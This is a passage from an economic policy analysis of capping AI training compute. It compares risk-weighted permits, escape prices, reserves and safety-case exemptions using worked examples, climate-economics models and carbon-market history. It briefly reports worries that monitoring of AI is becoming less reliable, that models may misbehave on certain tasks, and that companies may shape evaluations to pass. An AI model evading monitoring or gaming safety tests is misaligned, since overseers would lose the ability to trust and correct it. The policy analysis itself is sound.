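Joel Christoph described a version with tradable permits in an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier:

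permits needed = multiplier × units of compute

Christoph doesn't suggest any values, so this example uses a multiplier of 0.5 for a careful company, a multiplier of 2 for a careless one, and a cap of 100 permits. The amount of compute the two companies can use depends on who holds the permits.

| Permits held by the careful company | Permits held by the careless company | Careful company's compute | Careless company's compute | Total compute |
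|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Physical compute can therefore range from half the nominal cap to twice the cap, although the number of permits never changes. If the multipliers are accurate, the expected harm doesn't change either. Suppose a unit of compute with a multiplier of 1 does $10 million of expected harm. The careful company's units then do $5 million each and the careless company's do $20 million, so the total is $1 billion in every row.

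The multipliers can also keep careless developers from outbidding careful ones, a problem that a price ceiling makes worse. In the earlier example, a unit of compute was worth $90 million to a careless developer and $60 million to a careful one. With these multipliers, the careless developer needs two permits for the unit and will pay at most $45 million for each. The careful developer needs half a permit, so it can bid up to $120 million per permit.

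Better safeguards would also save a company a lot of money. At a permit price of $60 million, a company that uses 50 units pays $6 billion if its multiplier is 2 and $1.5 billion if it is 0.5. But this incentive disappears if safeguards improve so much that companies need fewer permits than are available. Suppose the two companies would use 150 units between them if permits were free. Once both have a multiplier of 0.5, they need only 75 of the 100 permits, so the price falls to zero and further safety work no longer saves either of them money on permits. A price floor would preserve some of the incentive.

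The total amount of physical compute matters, even when it is used carefully, if the danger depends on how far the whole field has advanced. Two hundred units of carefully run research might still produce an algorithm that less careful developers copy. The regulator could keep total compute from exceeding 100 units by making 1 the lowest multiplier and requiring four permits per unit from the careless company, which would preserve the careful company's relative advantage. But the scheme would then have no safety valve, because good evidence could only spare a company from needing extra permits.

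Mistaken multipliers can do more harm than having none. Suppose two companies are equally risky and should each have a multiplier of 1, but evaluators underrate one company's risk and give it 0.5, and overrate the other's and give it 2. If a unit of compute is worth $60 million to both, the underrated company would pay up to $120 million for a permit and the overrated one only $30 million. The underrated company buys all 100 permits and, if it has enough work for them, uses 200 units. Expected harm is $2 billion, twice as much as under an ordinary cap. The two errors don't cancel, because trading moves permits to the company whose risk is underrated.

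Christoph compares risk-weighted permits to bank regulation, which makes banks hold more capital against riskier assets. But bank regulation also shows how risk weights can be wrong. Before 2008, American banks needed little capital for mortgage securities with top credit ratings, so they bought a great many of them. Many of the ratings were badly wrong, and the agencies that gave them were paid by the firms that issued the securities. Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. That may be true, but a cap that treats every unit alike could also be an alternative to a bad set of multipliers.

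For enforcement, Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion without policing every run as it happens. Audits after the fact suit a harm that builds up slowly, but they would come too late for a catastrophic run. Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split their work into pieces too small to count as high-stakes, and that governments might use the monitoring to watch private research.

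### A higher cap for an approved safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Calero suggests capping each company's yearly research compute and raising the cap for a company whose approved safety case shows that it can manage the faster progress that would follow. The company would earn the increase by doing safety research rather than by paying a fee. That research would still cost money, but it would also become a way to get more compute.

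Under Christoph's scheme, companies compete for a fixed number of permits, but under Calero's, each company's increase adds to the industry's total. If ten companies each have a cap of 100 units and all of them qualify for 120, the total rises from 1,000 units to 1,200. Companies would probably qualify at about the same time, since each could copy the first argument that regulators accepted.

Calero's own essay contains a good argument against offering a higher cap in return for a safety case. Experts disagree about whether to worry most about an AI takeover, a gradual loss of human influence or a concentration of power, and about what would protect against any of these. Calero therefore thinks a general slowdown might be better than a fight over what counts as safe enough. The offer would reopen that fight, although the lower cap would stay in force during it.

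Calero also wants capabilities to grow slowly enough for tests to catch dangerous ones as they emerge. A higher cap shortens the time available for those tests. A safety case that was sound at the old pace may not be at the new one, so the regulator would need to approve the faster pace itself and be able to withdraw the increase.

### What Altman, Brockman and Amodei proposed

The heads of two leading AI companies published proposals on 30 November 2026 that also make progress depend partly on safeguards. Neither proposal is a permit market, because neither gives companies a quantity of compute to trade or a price at which to buy more.

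Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

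As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal to mean that there are no limits. This reading is a little harsh, since a rule that progress must wait for proof could be very strict if the standard of proof were high. But nobody can tell how strict the rule is until someone sets that standard.

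*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the leading American companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a pause but wants development to be slow enough to be safe. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would then test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

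Another part of the plan depends on time instead of evidence. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. This would give evaluators time to test the model without requiring them to reach a verdict. An agency could extend the wait. If it didn't, the company could then use the model for that work whatever the tests had found, unless the government used its separate power to block it.

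The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Lifland expects would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. Both estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

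### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent for a safety valve that opens on application. Developed countries agreed to stop producing CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996, and methyl bromide, which farmers used to fumigate soil, by 2005. Governments could apply for exemptions from both bans.

In 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on criteria for "essential uses" of CFCs. A use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. Users also had to limit their emissions, and existing stocks had to be insufficient. The main beneficiaries were people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs as a propellant.

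The 1997 criteria for "critical uses" of methyl bromide were more commercial. A government had to find that going without the chemical would cause significant market disruption and that users had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that research on alternatives was under way. Growers applied to their government, which submitted a request. An international committee of specialists reviewed it, and the treaty's members made the final decision at a meeting.

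The methyl bromide exemptions were very large at first. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States received exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes, some of which had to come from stockpiles. That was 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, more than the 30 per cent the treaty had allowed in each of the two years before the ban. American strawberry and tomato growers had pressed hard for exemptions. The amounts then fell almost every year, to about 235 tonnes in 2016, after which the United States stopped requesting them. Exemptions for CFC inhalers fell from thousands of tonnes a year in the late 1990s to nothing by the mid-2010s.

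So an application process can grant exemptions generously at first and still phase them out. Requiring applicants to renew their exemptions and keep looking for substitutes helped. Both rules could apply to compute, but the exemptions shrank mainly because the substitutes arrived. An AI company has no obvious substitute for compute, and better algorithms make each unit more useful, so its requests would probably grow.

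The treaty's members also required applicants to prove that they needed the chemical, whereas Christoph's evaluators would judge safety. A tonne of exempt methyl bromide harmed the ozone layer as much as any other tonne. The exemptions are therefore evidence that governments can ration a dangerous input by need, but not that they can tell which uses of it are safe. The closer parallel for AI is MIRI's draft treaty, under which a technical body may authorise a large run for medicine.

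### How much the evaluations can support

In 2026, people inside the leading companies said openly that they might not be able to show that their systems were safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that monitoring was becoming less reliable and that companies might have to slow down when they could no longer confidently demonstrate safety (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

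Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, auditors will have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies press them to approve. Companies will then probably carry on as before, but with official approval. This argument rests on incentives and the state of the science rather than a measured error rate, but it matches what OpenAI has said about its own position.

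Some of Westover's objections apply less to a valve than to the policy Westover criticizes, in which only a failed safety case stops a company. Westover compares that policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A compute cap already limits a company's pace, and a company whose safety case fails continues at the capped rate. A firm cap with an evidence-based valve therefore needs good evaluations only for the extra compute.

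Evaluations also tend to be better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, the tester has clear evidence of danger, but if it doesn't, the tester may have asked the wrong questions. It is therefore easier to justify a multiplier of 2 for a company that has failed a test than a multiplier of 0.5 for one that has passed, but the valve depends on multipliers below 1.

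A company may also change what it tests once the results decide how much compute it gets. Westover worries that companies would avoid releasing models, or running them on tasks where they might misbehave, because a bad result could block them. Amodei's plan would partly address this, because it would be harder to hide bad results from outside testers and evaluators with access much like an employee's. But even an accurate test of one model can miss other dangers. For example, a company might run its models safely and still let a foreign government steal the algorithms behind them.

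### Discretion and lobbying

Releasing permits on evidence requires officials to decide company by company, whereas a price ceiling sets one price for everyone. Westover fears favouritism, because a regulator judging complicated safety cases without agreed standards could treat two equally safe companies differently. In the example above, the difference between a multiplier of 0.5 and one of 2 was worth $4.5 billion to the company, which could afford to spend much of that on lawyers, lobbyists and favourable research.

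Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while risk assessment is so immature, but would still let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Amodei seems to agree on that last point. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his essay's warning against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

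Companies are trying to influence where the bar is set. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential legislative draft from Anthropic that Politico had obtained. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic would itself have to meet the bar it proposed, though there may be good reasons for setting it at that level. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a similar complaint about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, asking why Anthropic should help set the pace when it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

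A regulator can reduce the damage from a bad or biased decision by limiting how much compute depends on it. It could cap total physical compute at 110 units whatever the multipliers, make every increase expire after a year and require approved companies to pay an escape price as well. The approval requirement would keep out the developers with the worst safeguards, and the price would keep out low-value uses. Westover would wait longer, and suggests stopgap limits such as holding spending on research compute to 10 per cent of its end-2026 level, or to zero, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Auditors can check such a limit by counting, without judging safety.

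## Does a compute cap keep the world below a threshold nobody can locate?

The main argument against an escape price is that harm may jump from modest to catastrophic somewhere above the cap. Nobody knows how much compute is safe, although auditors can measure how much is used. Economists who studied the same worry about the climate found that a threshold is a weaker reason for a firm limit than one might expect, especially if the regulator doesn't know where the threshold is.

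### A catastrophe in Pizer's climate model

Weitzman's 1974 rule favours a fixed quantity when marginal damage is steep, and nothing is steeper than a threshold. In *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003), Pizer tested how much this matters. He reused his earlier model of the world economy and its many possible futures, adapted from one by the economist William Nordhaus, but let damage rise much more steeply with temperature. With T degrees of warming, the world loses this share of its output each year:

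share lost = D / (1 + D), where D = 0.013 × (T/3)ᵈ

The exponent d controls how steeply damage rises with warming. Three degrees of warming costs about 1.3 per cent of output whatever d is. If d is 2, the usual assumption, six degrees costs 4.9 per cent. If d is 12, Pizer's catastrophic case, four degrees costs 29 per cent and five degrees costs 86 per cent.

Pizer searched for the best tax and the best cap in each case:

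| | Gradual damage (d = 2) | Catastrophic damage (d = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the best tax | $138 billion | over $34 trillion |
| Gain from the best cap | $20 billion | about $600 billion more than the tax |
| Best tax per ton of carbon, 2010 to 2060 | $8 rising to $30 | $35 rising to over $500 |
| Best cap in billions of tons, 2010 to 2060 | 13 rising to almost 34 | 10 falling to less than 8 |

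In the catastrophic case, both policies averted a 5 per cent chance that warming would destroy more than half of the world's output by 2100. The cap did better, as Weitzman's rule predicts, but by less than 2 per cent of the total gain. Pizer also tried values of the exponent d between the two extremes, and the tax did better until d reached 6, where six degrees of warming destroys 45 per cent of output.

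The difference is small partly because averting the catastrophe is worth so much that any policy strict enough to do it captures nearly all of the gain, and partly because a cap on emissions doesn't directly control the temperature. In the model, between 50 and 78 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, and doubling the concentration warms the planet by 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. To be sure of staying below three degrees, a regulator has to set the cap for the most sensitive climate, and such a cap, like a high tax, cuts emissions too far in most futures.

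This second reason applies at least as strongly to compute. A FLOP limit controls an input, and the link between compute and dangerous systems is less well understood than the link between carbon and warming.

The percentages make the choice look less important than it is. The cap's $600 billion advantage in the catastrophic case is about five times the tax's $118 billion advantage in the gradual case. Pizer advised worrying first about getting some policy in place, but he accepted that hundreds of billions of dollars were worth attention too.

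The study also has limits that matter for an escape price. Pizer tested a pure tax and a pure cap, but no hybrid. He fixed each policy in advance for 50 years, with no adjustment as people learned more. He also assumed that in 2060 emissions would fall to 6 billion tons a year at no cost, because otherwise events in the distant future would have dominated the comparison. For AI, this would be like assuming that researchers will solve the safety problem by a certain date.

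The tax in the catastrophic case was high enough to prevent catastrophe in every future in the model. Pizer notes that this was possible only because the number of futures was finite, which limited the cost the tax had to overcome. The study therefore shows that a sufficiently high price can do almost as well as a cap. It doesn't support an escape price that a government chooses because companies can afford it.

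### When the regulator knows where the threshold is

The worked example reproduces Pizer's result on a small scale. In it, one more unit of compute is worth X − E million dollars and does E million dollars of ordinary harm. Suppose that using more than 55 units also triggers a disaster that costs $10 billion, twice what companies would gain from unlimited free compute when X is 100.

The table measures losses as before, against the best quantities without a disaster, which are 40, 50 and 60 units.

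| Policy | Use if X is 80, 100 or 120 | Chance of disaster | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80, 100, 120 | certain | 12,567 |
| Tax of 65 | 15, 35, 55 | none | 292 |
| Firm cap of 50 | 50, 50, 50 | none | 67 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, reserve of 5 at 60 | 40, 50, 55 | none | 8 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, open ceiling of 60 | 40, 50, 60 | one in three | 3,333 |
| Firm cap of 56 | 56, 56, 56 | certain | 10,103 |

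The best tax is 65, the lowest that keeps companies at 55 units when X is 120. It restrains them far too much when X is 80 but still achieves 98 per cent of the gain from a firm cap of 50. As in Pizer's model, almost all of the benefit comes from avoiding the disaster.

But the tax works only if the regulator knows the highest possible value of X. At a tax of 60, companies use 60 units when X is 120, and the average loss rises to 3,500. At 70, the loss is 467. Setting the tax 5 too low adds about 18 times as much loss as setting it 5 too high. An open ceiling also depends on knowing the highest X. A ceiling of 65 would be safe in this example, but if a breakthrough raised X to 130, companies would use 65 units and cross the threshold, while the reserve would still stop them at 55.

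So when the threshold is known, a fixed maximum is clearly better, and a reserve provides one with less waste than a firm cap. Opponents of price ceilings seem to have this situation in mind. The last row of the table shows how much their case depends on knowing the threshold. A firm cap set just one unit too high leads to disaster every time, because companies use all the permits whatever X is. The open ceiling of 60, with its lower cap and its floor, leads to disaster only when compute is at its most valuable.

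### When the threshold could be anywhere

There is some evidence that AI abilities can appear suddenly as compute grows. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Performance on other tasks jumped at other levels. Some researchers think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a nearly correct answer. Even if so, all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. Developers found these jumps by passing them. Nobody could predict where a given ability would appear, and the same is true of the ability to cause a catastrophe.

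When nobody knows where a threshold lies, expected damage rises smoothly instead of jumping at one point. Pizer imagines a climate threshold that is most likely three degrees above the pre-industrial temperature but could, with 95 per cent probability, lie anywhere from three degrees below it to nine degrees above. The world may already have crossed it, or may be safe for a century. Each extra degree raises the chance of having crossed it, so expected damage climbs much as it does in the gradual case, where taxes do well. Pizer therefore left this uncertainty out of the main simulations and placed the steep rise at three degrees. Including it would probably have reduced the cap's advantage.

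The arithmetic is simplest if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within some range. Each unit of compute inside the range then adds the same expected harm:

extra expected harm per unit = cost of the disaster / width of the range

In the worked example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units and the disaster costs 1,000. Each unit adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, so it adds 10 to expected harm. Marginal damage rises from E to E + 10, and its slope stays the same. The best quantities fall from 40, 50 and 60 units to 35, 45 and 55. The best hybrid is a cap of 45 units with a price floor of 45 and a price ceiling of 65, which gives the best quantity in all three cases.

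The possibility of disaster has made the cap tighter and the escape price higher, but companies can still buy unlimited permits at that price. Removing this option would hold them to 45 units when X is 120, with an average loss of 33. Replacing it with a reserve of 5 permits at 65 would let them use 50 units, with an average loss of 8. Neither fixed maximum protects against the threshold as it did before, because no quantity is safer than the quantities around it.

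This hybrid allows a 35 to 55 per cent chance of disaster, which nobody would accept for a real catastrophe. It is the best policy here only because the disaster costs $1 billion, less than the compute is worth. If the disaster costs 10,000, each unit adds 100 to expected harm. The first unit is worth 80 to companies in the low case and 100 in the middle case, so the best quantity in both is zero. In the high case, where X is 120, the best quantity is 10 units. If the disaster costs more than 12,000, no compute is justified in any of the three cases.

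A firm cap of 50 does very badly in these conditions, because companies would use all 50 units and run a 50 per cent chance of a disaster costing 10,000, an expected loss of 5,000. Adding an open ceiling at 60 would let them use ten more units in one case out of three, raising the expected loss to 5,333. The extra 333 matters, but anyone who objects to it has much stronger grounds to object to the 5,000 that the firm cap already allows.

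*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 2000) has a similar result for greenhouse gases. Any damage curve steep enough to make a cap better than a tax would also imply that the world should stop emitting altogether, so people who want only a modest reduction evidently don't believe the damage is that steep. The result depends on emissions building up over a long time, and Newell and Pizer make an exception for a stock less than about twenty times the yearly flow. AI research would fall well within that exception if compute grew as fast as in Gan's scenario. The result therefore can't be applied directly to AI, but the arithmetic above leads to a similar conclusion when the threshold could be anywhere.

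### What a firm cap has to assume

If the threshold is as likely to be just below the cap as just above it, the last unit of compute under the cap is as dangerous as the first unit over it. People often argue that a large enough catastrophe justifies refusing an escape price at any level. But an unlimited loss would also rule out the last unit under the cap, and even the very first unit of compute if it carried any chance of disaster.

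The argument does work if the regulator knows the cap is below the threshold. Suppose the industry used 50 units last year and nothing terrible happened, so the threshold must be between 50 and 100. If a disaster would cost 10,000, each unit above 50 adds 200 to expected harm, while units below 50 add nothing to the danger. The fifty-first unit is worth at most about 70 to companies and does about 250 of harm. The best policy is then a firm cap of 50, with a floor of 40 for years when compute is worth little. An open ceiling would be harmless only if its price were too high for anyone to pay.

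The same holds for a smaller disaster. If it costs 1,000, each unit above 50 adds 20, so marginal damage starts at 70 just above the cap. That equals the value of the next unit when X is 120. Knowing that 50 units are safe is enough to make a firm cap the best policy instead of an open ceiling.

Experience therefore gives the best reason for a firm cap, and it favours a cap near the level that developers have already reached. But surviving last year proves less about AI than it does in the example. A model trained last year may not cause damage until someone connects it to more tools or steals it. The same 50 units may also produce a more capable model this year if algorithms have improved.

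A regulator could have other grounds for thinking a level of compute is safe, such as tests of models trained with that much. The treaty drafts that ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP set the limit well below what the largest developers have already used, which leaves a wide margin. A cap far above present use, such as one that lets compute grow fourfold a year, has much less evidence behind it, so its exact level is a weaker reason to refuse a few more permits.

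### Weitzman's theorem about unlimited losses

Economists have argued about whether a catastrophe should count as an unlimited loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people today should give up for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

The proof makes the common assumption that a unit of consumption is worth more to people the less they have, and that its worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Future consumption is uncertain, and people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations. If they knew the spread, the probability of a loss might fall very fast as the loss gets larger, as in a bell curve. Because they don't, they have to average over many possible spreads, including very wide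 ones. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

As losses get larger, their probability can shrink more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows, in which case the expected value of that unit has no upper limit. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost anything today for a little more certainty. More data of the same kind won't remove the problem, because disasters are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability from it.

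Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization dies, and linked it to a number λ (lambda) that measures how much people would pay to reduce the risk of that death. The theorem states that the value of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. With the degree of risk aversion Weitzman considered plausible, the share of its consumption that a society would give up to avoid a probability q of extinction is:

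share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

Weitzman's example sets q at 0.005 and λ at 1,000, which gives a share of 83 per cent. If λ is 100, roughly the value that studies of individual risk-taking suggest for one person's life, the share is 33 per cent. Nobody knows the right λ for a civilization, so the analyst has to choose one, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

Besides climate change, Weitzman listed about half a dozen possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, including "runaway computer systems." At the time he thought climate change was the most serious, though he admitted this was little more than intuition. He compared the risks by how much people know about the extremes. Astronomers can count asteroids, so the chance of a large impact is small and fairly well known. By this test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than asteroids, or even harder to assess, since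 there is no long record to consult.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem's critics mostly object to its assumption that losses can be unlimited. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability curve for global warming, both with about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.5 degrees. If there is no limit on how valuable consumption can become, an extra unit is worth on average 13 times what it is worth today under the thin-tailed curve, and infinitely much under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck argues that an extra unit should be extremely valuable when consumption is near zero, but not infinitely valuable, since other policies put a finite value even on death. With a limit, the average value is finite under both curves, and in some cases the thin-tailed curve justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one.

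Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that leaving the limit out has an absurd consequence. Society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus also checked whether real economic disasters have a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that they probably don't, unless people are much more averse to risk than they normally seem. But every country in the data survived to report its losses, so the data are little evidence about an event that would leave no one to report it.

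Nordhaus also objects that the theorem shows the expected loss is enormous but doesn't determine the best policy, which depends on how much each action changes that loss. If a disaster is coming whatever people do, its size is irrelevant to the decision. For compute, an unlimited loss would be no reason to refuse ten more permits at home if foreign developers were certain to cross the threshold anyway. Horowitz and Lange show in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014) that even when Weitzman's measure applies, society should devote only a finite amount to protection.

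Weitzman replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), saying he cared more about the basic idea than the particular mathematics. He had already answered the point about limits in the theorem paper, where he argued that an analyst can replace infinity with a large finite number, but the conclusion then depends on the number chosen. This seems right, and it is a reason for caution about any claim to have calculated the correct escape price.

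Weitzman's argument is a reason to spend more on avoiding catastrophe and to distrust precise estimates of its cost. It would support a much lower cap on compute. It isn't a reason to prefer a firm cap to one with a safety valve, unless the regulator has reason to think the danger rises sharply at the cap.

Learning might make the tail less important. *Fat Tails in Environmental Economics* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reviews climate models in which a planner watches the temperature and updates its beliefs. The tail stays fat, but the planner can usually correct its policy because fast warming is quick to detect and slow warming leaves more time to respond. An AI regulator could rely on learning only if warning signs appeared long enough before the threshold for it to act, since it could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

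### How well compute measures the danger

The threshold is presumably at some level of capability, which developers can reach with different amounts of compute. So far we have assumed that it is at some amount of compute.

The largest difficulty for a compute cap is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of up to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year, close to the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

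Developers can also move compute out of the training run. A model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length or makes several attempts and picks the best, and both use more compute each time the model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways a model can become riskier without extra training. It adds that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one and get comparable abilities with much less compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing legal threshold counts training compute, and none creates a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

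*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring both uses together, with a score like this:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of compute adds to performance. If they were equal, a developer could cut training compute to a tenth, increase the compute used to run the model tenfold and get the same score. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and the weights would probably differ between tasks. A limit based on the measure would still cover some models that a limit on training compute alone would miss.

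Researchers disagree about what to do with such a weak measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps, which would use compute thresholds, avoid them, or combine them with measures closer to the actual risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) belongs to the third camp and recommends against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI as systems whose performance is within a year of the best. That definition adjusts as algorithms improve, but it only compares systems with each other, so it can't show whether the best one is already too dangerous or still quite safe.

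*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends compute as a practical stand-in because evaluations can't cover every danger a new system might pose. It would let regulators revise thresholds quickly in response to algorithmic progress.

Most of this debate is about thresholds that trigger reports or tests. If such a threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, some harmless developers file reports and some risky ones escape scrutiny for a while. A cap meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be much more accurate, or much lower. A cap on the industry's total compute counts the compute used to run models as well as to train them, which avoids one of the problems. But most of that compute may go to harmless work for customers, so the total is an even poorer guide to how close anyone is to a dangerous capability.

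### What better algorithms do to a cap and its escape

Better algorithms also weaken the main justification for a firm cap, which is that the capped amount has proved safe in the past. Suppose 50 units were safe last year, and algorithms now do three times as much with each unit. Those 50 units are now equivalent to 150 of last year's, far beyond the tested range. To stay within that range, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 17 units, or to less than one if efficiency improved sixtyfold.

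If the regulator leaves the cap where it is, companies will eventually cross the threshold with or without an escape. Extra permits make this happen sooner. The time lost doesn't depend on where the threshold is:

months lost = 12 × log(use / cap) / log(yearly improvement in algorithms)

Here "use" means the compute companies use after buying the extra permits. A reserve that lets them exceed the cap by 20 per cent brings the crossing forward by about two months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and by about two weeks if they improve sixtyfold. An open ceiling can bring it forward much further. If X rose to 300 in the worked example, a ceiling of 60 would let companies use 240 units against a cap of 50, which would bring the crossing forward by 17 months at the threefold rate.

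These figures are based on the assumptions that danger depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves at the same rate under every policy. The second assumption is doubtful because researchers use compute to find better algorithms, so a tight cap should slow them down. Extra permits would then shorten the time before the world reaches the threshold by somewhat more than the formula implies.

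Still, two months is small compared with what the regulator loses by leaving the cap unchanged for a year. The reserve matters more if the regulator tightens the cap as fast as algorithms improve, because effective compute then stays level and a release of 20 per cent could take companies over a threshold they would otherwise never have reached. In that case, the regulator would have to shrink the reserve along with the cap.

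## What carbon markets and fisheries show about whether caps and escape prices hold

A limit on compute works only if the government keeps to it when permits become expensive. No government has run a permit market for compute, but several have run one for pollution or fish, and a few of those markets have had very high prices. Governments then tended to rewrite the cap, the escape price or the reserve, sometimes within months, but rarely scrapped the market.

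### A firm cap in Los Angeles and a soft one in Denmark

In 1994 air regulators in Southern California set up RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, to cap smog-forming pollution from several hundred refineries, factories and power plants. It had no price ceiling, and the rules only required a review if the price averaged more than $15,000 a ton. Companies couldn't save permits for later years, so they had no stock to draw on when permits were short.

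In 2000 California ran short of electricity, and old gas-fired plants ran far more than usual. A permit for a ton of nitrogen oxides, which cost about $4,300 on average in 1999, cost more than $45,000 in 2000. In May 2001 the regulators took the largest power producers out of the market, ordered them to install pollution controls and let them cover excess emissions by paying $15,000 a ton into a fund for emission cuts elsewhere. The power producers rejoined in 2007, and the regulators cut the total number of permits by more than a fifth between 2007 and 2011.

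So the firm cap acquired an escape price anyway, but regulators chose it in a crisis and offered it only to the companies that had caused the shortage. A company that had bought permits at $45,000 a ton paid three times what a power plant later paid. Any company that foresaw the rescue would have gained by delaying the installation of controls, as Pizer expected of companies that doubt a cap will last. The case is a good argument for announcing an escape price in advance. It is weaker evidence about a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the regulators in Los Angeles were weighing some extra smog against blackouts.

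Denmark chose the opposite design. From 2001 its power companies paid 40 kroner, the charge of roughly $5 described earlier, for each ton of carbon dioxide above a cap that fell from 22 million tons to 20 million by 2003. The government kept the charge low partly because Danish power stations competed with Norwegian and Swedish ones that faced no such cap. In dry years, when Nordic hydropower ran short, exporting coal-fired electricity was well worth the charge. The government easily kept to the charge, but total emissions depended on rainfall and the price of electricity.

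In 2005 the European Union's carbon market replaced the Danish scheme. Its penalty was 40 euros a ton, more than seven times the Danish penalty. A company that paid the Danish penalty owed nothing more, but one that paid the EU penalty still had to hand over the missing permits the following year, which made the payment a punishment.

### A reserve that ran out

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in about ten north-eastern US states, has sold permits from a reserve in more years than California or New Zealand. Since 2014, the states have sold a fixed number of extra permits whenever bids in a quarterly auction would push the price above a preset level. The *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025), by Potomac Economics, the market's monitoring consultancy, gives most of the history. The table lists the years in which the reserve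 opened.

| Year | Escape price | Extra permits sold (millions) | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 | $4.00 |
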